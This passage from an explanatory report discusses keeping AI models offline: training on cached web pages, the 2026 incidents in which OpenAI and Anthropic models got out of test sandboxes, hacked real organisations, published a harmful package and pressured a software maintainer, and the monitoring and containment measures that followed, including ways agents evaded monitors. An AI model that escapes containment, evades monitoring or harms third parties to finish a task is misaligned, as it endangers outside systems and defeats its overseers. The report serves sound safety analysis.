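0.2 + 0.8 × min(h/10, 1),

where h is the number of different searches in the successful attempt that used the fewest. If one attempt succeeds after only two searches, the question earns 0.36, however long the other attempts took. A question that always takes at least ten searches earns the full 1. The researchers also subtract a penalty when the model keeps opening documents instead of searching for new ones, a habit that it otherwise develops during training.

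This resembles AlphaGo Zero's self-play, with stored documents in place of the rules of Go. The documents are a less reliable check than the rules, because the frozen model can misread them, but a better one than R-Zero's method of trusting the most common answer. After training from only 1,280 starting documents, a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights improved from 54.5% to 72.3% on *BrowseComp-Plus*. Its average over six tests, most of which use the live web, rose from 51.3% to 62.5%.

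*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) compares two models that search with both images and text. They had identical settings, but one trained on stored Wikipedia pages and the other with a live Google service. After one pass through the training data, the model trained with live search was 1.88% more accurate on average over five tests, but training on stored pages was 13 times as fast. *OffSeeker* (2026) also reports strong results in live searches from a research agent trained entirely offline.

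These were fairly small models, and the largest AI companies publish much less about how they train theirs. But OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with a stored copy of the web, so the approach is evidently practical at that scale too.

Somebody still has to collect the pages. *MM-DeepResearch* (2026) used GPT to write likely search queries and fetched the results in advance. A developer could have people or a weaker, more trusted model do the same for an isolated AI. This is easy for a test, where the questions and answers already exist. In real research, nobody knows beforehand which pages will matter, and the most useful one might be in a field nobody thought to include.

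### Cached search in ChatGPT

OpenAI also offers customers an option that limits ChatGPT's searches to saved pages, as described in *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*. The option is available to certain businesses, schools, healthcare providers and government bodies, and some regulated customers get it by default. In certain restricted modes, OpenAI may switch off web search altogether.

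OpenAI recommends the stored version for general research on stable subjects. It warns that pages may be missing or out of date, particularly if they are on small sites, are on sites that block automated visitors, or require a login. OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh a page by any particular time, and ChatGPT can't always tell the user when a page was saved, so someone who has to prove what a page contained on a certain day needs another source. If a page is missing, the user can upload the document or paste in its text.

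Customers use this option mainly to control where their data goes, and ChatGPT itself still runs on OpenAI's computers, so it is much less isolated than an air-gapped system. The same restriction also helps contain a model, because a model that can read live web pages can sometimes use that access to act. While preparing its tests for Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic found that a model with a tool for opening any web address could send code it had written to public websites that would run it. That code could then make any web request from outside the model's sandbox, which would not be possible if the model could read only stored copies of pages. Anthropic responded by allowing the model to open only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results.

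A saved web page can still be unsafe for an AI to read, because the copy keeps any false information on the page and any hidden instructions meant to take control of the AI.

### What a copy leaves out

A stored copy of the web can be fairly fresh if its owner updates it often, but some work requires information that is only hours or minutes old. A model defending a company's computers needs information about a security flaw announced that morning. Air traffic, stock prices and the number of free hospital beds change too fast for any stored copy to stay current.

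A saved web page also usually can't respond to visitors as a live one does. A copy of an airline's home page won't show which seats are free on Tuesday. Developers can partly get around this by building working imitations of websites. In 2023 Shuyan Zhou and colleagues released WebArena, a set of realistic sites that researchers can run on their own computers, including an online shop and a discussion forum. An agent can place an order in the shop and change its records, but there is no real payment or delivery.

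An AI can get good practice at filling in forms from such an imitation, but it learns much less about what happens afterwards, because the imitation can produce only the consequences its builders programmed. Real customers return things for reasons nobody predicted, and real suppliers go bankrupt. An AI that negotiates with a simulated supplier learns how the simulation responds, or how a language model responds if one plays the supplier.

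Research has the same limit. If no saved paper records how a new battery material behaves, someone outside has to make the material, test it and bring back the result.

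## What happened when developers tried to keep models off the internet?

By 2026 the largest AI companies regularly tested how well their models could break into computers. They ran most of these tests in sandboxes that should have had no internet connection. Several times the models got online anyway, and in some cases broke into real organizations' systems. By the end of October, OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models on the live internet, and Anthropic had removed live internet access from its internal tests.

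### OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models used a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the working systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the models were looking for the answers to the security test they were taking.

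Babcock and colleagues described nearly the same situation in 2016, in which an AI breaks out of Super Mario Brothers to get a higher score. Nobody had given OpenAI's models a hostile aim, but they had to pass a test whose answers were outside their isolated environment.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then went through the remaining work one job at a time.

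A wider review of OpenAI's models' activity followed. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story from October 23, reports that OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity tied to its AI agents. That number counts notifications, so it is a poor measure of how much damage the agents did.

### Anthropic searches its own records

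The disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access, and within a day it found three incidents, involving six runs. In each incident, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other.

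The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software library, which was available for about an hour. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application. The two companies that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

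Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Those six runs had no working barrier to the internet, so this rate is not an estimate of how often a sandbox fails.

The search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

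Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. By September 9 it had concluded that the models were also misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

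The new evidence came partly from restarting the models from points in the original transcripts and editing what they saw. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous. In July's account, the research model had stopped its attack once it realized that its target was real, which Anthropic had found encouraging, but in most of the reruns it continued.

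Anthropic also built a simulated test that models could not solve within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how well these figures predict behavior on the real internet.

### A test with the internet switched on

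The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident on August 4. This time, the institute had deliberately given the model, Mythos 5, internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. The model took unauthorized actions online, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute found no resulting harm and said the model had not escaped its sandbox.

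The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but the rate of attacks did not fall. When the researchers asked the model separately whether such an attack would be harmful, its answer was often yes.

### A second failure at OpenAI

By mid-August, OpenAI had tightened its sandboxes and was adding further barriers between its models and the internet. Another incident still occurred on September 20, when one of its internal research models exploited a configuration mistake during a training run and got online. Reuters describes the access as brief and limited. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

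During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that making such arguments as rigorous for AI will be hard.

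### A broken wall, a missing wall and an open door

People often cite these incidents together as proof that boxing doesn't work, but they had different causes and support different conclusions.

The Hugging Face incident is the strongest evidence against relying on a sandbox, because the models got through a barrier that engineers had built deliberately. Babcock and colleagues had recommended several dissimilar layers of containment because they expected such failures. The incident doesn't show that a model could cross an air gap. A software sandbox usually runs on a machine connected to other systems, which a model can reach if the software fails.

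Anthropic's four incidents show that a developer can wrongly believe it has isolated a model, but not how strong that isolation has to be. Much of the remedy is simple. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run cyber tests in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to check that each task can be solved, because a model that can't reach its intended target tends to look for another way. In two of the July incidents, Claude went looking online after it had trouble reaching the fictional target.

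Another recommendation is that testers write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If nothing actually blocks access, the first sentence is still a valid instruction, but the second is false and gives the model a reason to treat every real system it finds as part of the simulation.

The British test didn't block the model's access to the internet, so it can't count as a failure of containment, but it does suggest how much containment might be preventing. The argument for allowing live access in such a test is that a model may behave differently on the real internet than in an imitation, and researchers want to find out before customers use it. Anthropic says the field needs a broader discussion of how to weigh that realism against the risk.

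In OpenAI's September incident, the model partly broke through a barrier and partly took advantage of a missing one. People made the mistake, but the model found and used it. That distinction will matter less as models get better at finding mistakes, because they will be able to escape through small errors that no model would have noticed in 2024.

Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. This is probably right, and it is a good argument for network isolation. But the company also wants Claude to behave well when isolation fails, and the reruns showed that it could not count on Claude to do so.

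### Offline by policy

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on October 9, describes further cases, mostly less serious. In these, Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It says the effects were minimal.

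A model with ordinary web access can do something it shouldn't just by filling in a form. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. Tests that use web search, such as the version of Humanity's Last Exam that the company ran for its September model, would presumably now need stored copies of web pages.

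OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced a broader change on October 23. The company had concluded that "the responsible approach is to conduct frontier model training with no internet access", given the state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Its models now train on a large collection of cached pages and on simulated versions of the web. According to Prokerala's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI reasoned that live access is useful for teaching a model to browse, but also lets a capable, misaligned agent affect systems that the company doesn't control. The policy will remain until OpenAI thinks its safeguards justify wider access.

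The company also now requires a boundary to hold even when the model is trying to get around it. To test its boundaries against this standard, it had teams of its strongest models attack them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that these agents generated hundreds of billions of tokens, about as much text as GPT-3 was trained on. Some escaped the virtual machines used as their sandboxes. Others passed signals between tasks that should have been separate, using hidden channels similar to those Lampson described in 1973. OpenAI sent fixes to the makers of the affected open-source software and added monitoring for the hidden channels.

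OpenAI said the agents had found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, though it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about. Using models to attack the sandbox is probably the best test available, but the results depend on how capable those models are and whether they use their full ability. The next model may also be better at escaping than any of the models used in the test.

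On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published the results of a three-week test of the system OpenAI had used in July to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring and reported that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored at all when the test began. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in August that its earlier monitoring had focused partly on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, unless the two descriptions refer to different systems. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring of all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. It also requires monitoring whenever Astra, a model that may have especially dangerous hacking skills, uses tools.

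The ban on live access was still in force on November 18, when OpenAI described its safeguards again. By then its strongest models were continually testing the containment, and a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company had also begun requiring one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

These policies made part of Yudkowsky and Soares's account out of date. They had written that models had no internet access during training, and had treated the idea of laboratories boxing an AI as quaint. By 2026 OpenAI was training some models with live internet access, and it then decided to box them. Yudkowsky and Soares's wider complaint, that companies connect their AIs to everything, still applies after release, because OpenAI's rule covers only models in development and its customers' models can still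 go online.

### What the isolation cost

The most visible cost was time. Both companies stopped valuable work, sometimes before they knew how long it would take to make it safe.

| Company | Work it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use internet tools | From July; many Astra runs still paused on August 18 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
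| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 |
| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | Resumed by August 31 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks; some still paused on August 31 |

OpenAI's two dated pauses add up to about 25 of the 72 days between its July disclosure and October 1. The company lost less than a third of its progress, because the pauses didn't cover exactly the same work and smaller-scale research continued. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) points out that both companies were slowing or pausing some of their work, but neither was stopping.

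Some of the delay should not happen again, because the companies were rebuilding systems they can now keep using. OpenAI moved its safety research to the new environments first so that this work would lose the least time.

Monitoring requires ongoing computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as the model activity being watched. If 1,000 chips are generating a model's attempts at a task, the monitors need about 200 more. The figure varies a good deal between jobs, and it isn't a share of the company's total computing, which also includes work such as adjusting the model's weights.

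Most of the system is automatic. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to investigators that are slower and use more compute, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Together, these steps could take an hour, which is a long time in such incidents. The harmful package that Mythos 5 published was online for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it in that time.

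Anthropic therefore built a classifier that can block actions before they happen. When it detects an attempt to escape a test or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also found that one kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

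Starting in April, before it knew about any of the incidents, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to product work by early summer. The effort focused on the company's own systems and, as Anthropic admits, overlooked tests run by outside partners.

Neither company has published measurements of how much worse a leading model becomes if it never practices on the live web, though this is the drawback that matters most to the usefulness of isolation. Experiments with small models and stored pages suggest that the loss in search skills may be slight. OpenAI's decision suggests that it considers the loss tolerable, but the company made that decision under pressure, after two incidents.

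### Why a company is harder to seal than a server

People inside the leading companies had said they couldn't simply disconnect their models from the internet. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the live internet* (2026), a reprint of a TechCrunch article, quotes two of them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that if a company cut its data centers off from the internet, its researchers would practically have to move into them, however remote they were. He doubted the safety benefit would justify that burden for a company acting alone.

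The other was an anonymous security engineer at OpenAI, who complained in September that people kept asking why the company couldn't just unplug the model. The engineer said that training runs need many kinds of tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments where models practice.

A few weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had cut off the model from the live web. This is easier than the physical air gap Adler had described, which would surround the whole data center and cut off the researchers as well. OpenAI's researchers can presumably still connect to the data center from their desks, and Constantin reports that full isolation is not yet possible because tests need some outside links to run and to be watched. The announcement therefore doesn't refute Adler's objection to an air gap.

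RAND, an American research institute, described what such a facility might need in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five levels of protection against theft, from the first, which should stop amateurs, to the fifth, which should stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable government hackers. For the fifth level, they recommend measures including completely isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on how fast data can leave. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had similarly proposed secure AI infrastructure that included systems able to operate offline, isolated from untrusted networks.

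RAND's levels are meant to keep thieves from stealing a model's weights, and a design that does this well may do less to contain the model. Suppose a data center's only link to the outside carries a million bits a second. A thief would need about three months to copy a one-terabyte model through it, long enough for someone to notice, but a harmful command of a thousand characters would get through in less than a hundredth of a second. To contain a model, developers have to control what a link carries as well as how much. A completely isolated network helps with both problems because it has no link for a thief or a model to use.

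A single server is fairly easy to isolate. Companies sell government agencies disconnected systems that run a model whose weights don't change from day to day. A few trusted people can install updates by hand, and a visitor can check that no network cable is connected.

A company developing new models has to run tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, sometimes at several sites. Its researchers install new software, copy data, fix failed jobs and change training tasks all day. If each change had to cross an air gap on a drive, a researcher who now corrects a mistake in ten minutes might have to wait for the next delivery.

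The more environments a company runs, the more likely it is to misconfigure one, even when everyone is careful. If it has 1,000 separate training and test environments, and each has a 99.9% chance of having no configuration error, there is about a 63% chance that at least one has an error, assuming the errors are independent. With a single environment, the chance would be 0.1%. Anthropic's partner left the internet connected in a few tests, and a model at OpenAI needed only one misconfigured system. An air gap around the whole building would make many of these errors harmless, since a misconfigured machine inside it still couldn't reach the internet. This is the main safety argument for air-gapping the whole building, which is the expensive option, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced plans to do so for all its research.

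## Would an isolated AI develop slowly or be overtaken?

Critics of boxing often say that an isolated AI would "fall behind", which can mean two things. The AI might learn slowly because it has too little contact with the world, though AlphaGo Zero learned faster than any human player without contact with any of them. Or it might learn at a good speed and still lose its lead, because connected AIs and the people who use them learn faster. Similarly, a laboratory that stopped reading other people's papers might work well for years and still end up last in its field.

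### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, gave the best-known argument for slow learning in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, which argues against the idea that an AI could quickly redesign itself into a superintelligence. In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet says there is no such thing as general intelligence, because a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He adds that the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does, and that much of that intelligence is in civilization rather than in people's heads.

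Chollet argued that a human brain in the body of an octopus would probably not survive for long on the sea floor. He also pointed to children who grow up without human contact and never develop normal human abilities. He added that science has advanced at a roughly steady rate even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially. If he is right, an isolated AI would develop very poorly, however good its design.

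In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky responded to Chollet's charge that his opponents treat intelligence as a superpower with "almost supernatural" effects. Yudkowsky called that a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. Surroundings can't explain the difference between the two species, since chimpanzees raised in human homes have never learned to talk. Yudkowsky also wrote that the civilization of 2017 might look like magic to someone from 1517. This comparison supports Chollet at least as much as Yudkowsky, because human brains hardly changed in those 500 years while the surrounding culture changed enormously.

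The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to another step in Chollet's essay, its use of the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no search method beats blind trial and error on random problems. Aaronson considered the theorem trivial and was "profoundly annoyed" that anyone would draw conclusions about AI from it. Real problems have patterns, so one system can be better than another at nearly all the problems people care about.

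Language models support Chollet in one respect, because they got most of their ability from what civilization had written down. But his argument applies less to isolated AI than it seems to, because developers can copy that written record onto a disk and give it to an isolated system, which nobody could do for a child in the wilderness. An air-gapped language model is cut off only from what people have learned since its last update. Chollet's argument applies much more strongly to an AI that developers train without human knowledge.

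### What happened to isolated societies

Human history offers some evidence about what isolation does to a culture. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. If each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. Kremer also assumes that over most of history, better technology led to more people instead of richer ones. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size:

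growth rate = k × population,

where k is a constant. Doubling the population doubles the percentage by which it grows, so four times as many people are added each year.

Rising seas separated several human populations at the end of the last Ice Age, around 12,000 years ago, which gave Kremer a natural experiment. According to Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic*, he ranked these populations as of around 1500. The Old World had the most land and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with cities, farming and elaborate calendars, followed by mainland Australia and then Tasmania, which lacked even the boomerang.

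The order fits the theory, but four regions would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24, and these regions differed in climate, crops and animals. The ranking is also better evidence about size than about isolation, because the Old World and the Americas were equally cut off from each other and the Old World still ranked first.

Tasmania is the most troubling case because its people apparently lost tools they had once had. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, lists bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs among the likely losses over about 8,000 years. *Model 9*, a tutorial on his theory, stresses that he didn't think the Tasmanians were less intelligent or skillful than mainlanders. He blamed the size of the group. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, most people do worse than that expert, and a lucky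 few do better. The average skill changes in each generation by

−a + b × (0.577 + ln N),

where a is how far a typical copy falls short of the expert, b is how much copies vary, and N is the number of learners. With more learners, somebody is more likely to surpass the expert and give the next generation a better model to copy. If a is seven times b, the break-even population is about 616. A group of 4,000 would keep improving, while a group of 400 would gradually lose the skill.

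Other researchers dispute both the history and the theory. Beth Gott argued in 2002 that a lack of evidence that Tasmanians made fire doesn't show that they couldn't. Vaesen and colleagues (2016) criticized the whole approach of explaining such changes by population size. They noted that Henrich's model was meant to explain one archaeologist's interpretation of the Tasmanian record as showing a slow decline until Europeans arrived. Henrich and several colleagues replied that the critics had ignored studies linking population size to innovation.

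A comparison of Pacific islands gives the theory better support. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* found, in a sample of only ten societies, that fishing technology was simpler where populations were small. Malekula had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of fishing tool, while Hawaii had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Hawaii also had little contact with other islands, so a large enough population can apparently make up for isolation. The paper notes that two earlier studies of mainland peoples found no such effect, but that neither had data on contact between groups.

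The Tasmanian pattern applies only partly to an AI. Tasmanians had to pass on every skill before its last expert died, but a model's weights stay the same for as long as somebody keeps the file. A developer can also run thousands of copies, so an isolated system can have a large population. But the copies may add less than the same number of people would, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes make b small in Henrich's equation, so a large N helps very little.

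An isolated AI that trained on its own output could still get worse. The closest parallel to Tasmania is R-Zero, where the answers the system generated for its own training became less accurate with each round.

### How much a model can discover from what it has

Mathematics is a good place to look for the opposite result because it needs no laboratory. OpenAI's 722 papers from October 2026 cover 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports full solutions for 63% of them and special cases for another 27%. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between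 $100 and $1,000.

Some of the results came from combining existing ideas. One 199-page paper proves that no zero of the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, this rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip where the unknown zeros could lie. Nobody had ruled them out in a strip of any fixed width before. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this proof, which probably required far more than three hours of computing.

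Other papers contain ideas that look new. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof's central construction was unlike those that experts had been using. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for as long as he had known her, and she found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help.

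The model's results also built on one another. One of its papers, on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release. A system can therefore accumulate knowledge without waiting for outsiders, as long as its earlier results are right.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the day after releasing them, and Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for advanced mathematics. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026) traces the withdrawals to a sign error. A proof checker in an isolated system could catch an error like that in any proof written in Lean. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the model made no publishable progress on more than nine out of ten.

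It is less clear whether these discoveries came from an isolated system. OpenAI didn't state in its announcement whether the model could search the web. The announcement links to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which describes a September attempt with the same internal model, in which agents could run code and read a cached copy of the internet. If the October work used the same arrangement, the model had no live connection but could read a large amount of stored material. The results would then be evidence that a model can be useful without internet access if it has good stored sources, but not that it can be useful without human knowledge.

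An August test came closer to full isolation. OpenAI had announced ten mathematical advances by its Astra model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Alpöge said that the public version of Claude Fable reproduced about half of them within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet. The article called for a like-for-like public comparison before drawing conclusions. Fable also had an advantage over Astra, because Astra had just shown that an AI could solve those particular problems.

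Success in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complains that OpenAI disclosed so little about its procedure that nobody can tell whether the method works where proofs can't be checked. Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for any of the mathematical results. He expects some to emerge once people understand the ideas, so much of the results' value depends on what happens after they leave the isolated system.

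### Experiments, customers and the ability to act

Most subjects require evidence that thinking can't supply. How much isolation slows progress in them depends on how long the evidence would take to collect even without isolation. For example, if an isolated AI can order experiments, but people spend two days in total taking each request outside and bringing the result back, isolation adds two days to each experiment.

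| Experiment | Connected AI | Isolated AI | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year drug trial | 730 days | 732 days | 0.3% |
| Aging test on a battery | 30 days | 32 days | 7% |
| Change to a website, tried on real customers | 1 day | 3 days | 200% |
| Program that runs inside the box | 1 minute | 1 minute | None |

A connected rival would gain almost nothing in the drug trial, because internet access doesn't make patients respond to a drug any faster, but it would gain a great deal in work that consists of many quick experiments on the outside world.

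Customers are another source of evidence. If a hundred paid testers each held 20 conversations a day with a boxed model, they would need about 137 years to match what 100 million users produce in a single day at one conversation each. A developer can make up much of this shortfall by releasing one model to the public and bringing records of its use into the box where it trains the next one, but a developer that never releases a model has no such records.

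The 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous independent researcher Gwern, argues that the ability to act is an advantage in itself. It compares "tool AIs", which only supply information to people, with "agent AIs", which act on their own. Gwern expects agents to be more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from, and more valuable because they don't have to wait for a person to approve each step.

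An AI that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them. Suppose it is finding a material's melting point to the nearest of 1,024 temperature settings. If it chooses each test, it can test the middle of the remaining range every time, so ten tests are enough. If it can only read the results of tests that someone else ran in random order, it will need about 683 on average.

An isolated AI can still make many of the choices that matter for learning. It can decide how long to think, which lemma to try and which practice problem to attempt next, and it can run code to see what happens. In the melting-point example, a person could carry ten requests to a laboratory, each only ten bits long. Language models also acquired much of their ability by predicting fixed text, without taking any actions, which no one in 2016 would have expected from Gwern's argument.

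Gwern's commercial prediction has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that companies are trying to make their AIs more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. A customer who wants an assistant to book a flight has little reason to pay for one that can only recommend an airline.

### One project against the rest of the world

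An isolated AI could learn quickly and still fall behind everyone else combined. The economist Robin Hanson argued along these lines in an exchange with Yudkowsky that began in 2008 and was published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson thinks progress comes mostly from a great many small innovations that people make in different places and exchange. No car company mines its own iron, writes its own accounting software and discovers its own physics. He expected AI projects to work the same way, so one that borrowed tools and ideas from others would beat one that did everything itself. The world economy might eventually double every month or faster, compared with about every 15 years recently, but he expected many participants to share in that growth. A closed project would gain on its own only by inventing more than everyone else.

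Erdil and Besiroglu make a similar point in a podcast, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion" credits engines alone and leaves out the accompanying changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. By analogy, an isolated AI would lack most of what turns intelligence into economic growth.

Yudkowsky expected an AI to eventually make what he called a fast, local jump. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him defining "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "Local" means that one AI would become far smarter than anything else around. He argued that humans surpassed chimpanzees through fairly modest changes to the brain, without trading ideas with other species. An AI that could improve its own design would also get better at making further improvements. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if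 each fission causes slightly less than one more on average, and keeps growing if it causes slightly more than one.

Hanson's side can point out that no country has pulled far ahead of the rest, even though knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. Yudkowsky answers that knowledge spreads across borders, so the leading country can't keep its advantage to itself. An AI's improvements to its own code might spread much less. If so, isolating an AI that has enough computing power would do little to slow its jump in capability, and might even help keep the improvements from reaching anyone else.

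The events of 2026 partly support both men. An unreleased OpenAI model produced hundreds of results that no public model had, so a company can lead for a while with work it keeps private. But OpenAI's lead over its nearest rival was small. OpenAI announced the 7/8 result on October 6, and 45 days later Alpöge released the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which makes that result redundant.

The Navier–Stokes problem shows how many ways knowledge can move between rivals. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluids can break down from a smooth start. A post by Willison (2026), also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, describes how the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems with AI help for almost a year and made a breakthrough on August 15. On September 1, OpenAI heard rumors that somebody had solved two famous problems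 and set its own agents to work. The agents had a solution about 88 hours after the first ones started.

Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof used a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, although OpenAI denied copying and said that its model had solved an easier related problem by completely different means. The pair had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI said nobody had looked at those drafts, but that it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. There is no evidence that the drafts were used to train the model that found the proof.

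Hanson's argument is about closed projects, and OpenAI's was far from closed. Its agents read only stored pages, but its staff heard the rumor, read other people's papers and collected data from customers. A developer can isolate a model while staying connected to the world itself, bringing the model new knowledge and letting very little out. The model then lags behind the world by the time between updates, which might be a few weeks. Hanson's objection applies fully only if developers also stop bringing in new knowledge.

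This suggests that current developers are closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he was predicting a later kind of AI that can improve itself with little help.

### What falling behind would change

If connected AIs overtake an isolated one, the isolated AI becomes less dangerous. If it escaped with two-year-old knowledge, it would try software flaws that people have already fixed, and it would face defenders with better tools. This helps only if the more advanced AIs are working for people, and only with weaknesses that people can repair. It would not help much against manipulation, for example, because a gatekeeper in 2030 will be about as open to flattery as one in 2026.

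The same lag makes the isolated AI less useful as protection. A company might build one to find security flaws before attackers do, or to check the work of AIs it doesn't trust. If attackers have systems a generation ahead, the isolated AI will tend to find flaws that the attackers are already using. A deceptive AI may also be able to hide things from the isolated AI if the isolated AI is weaker.

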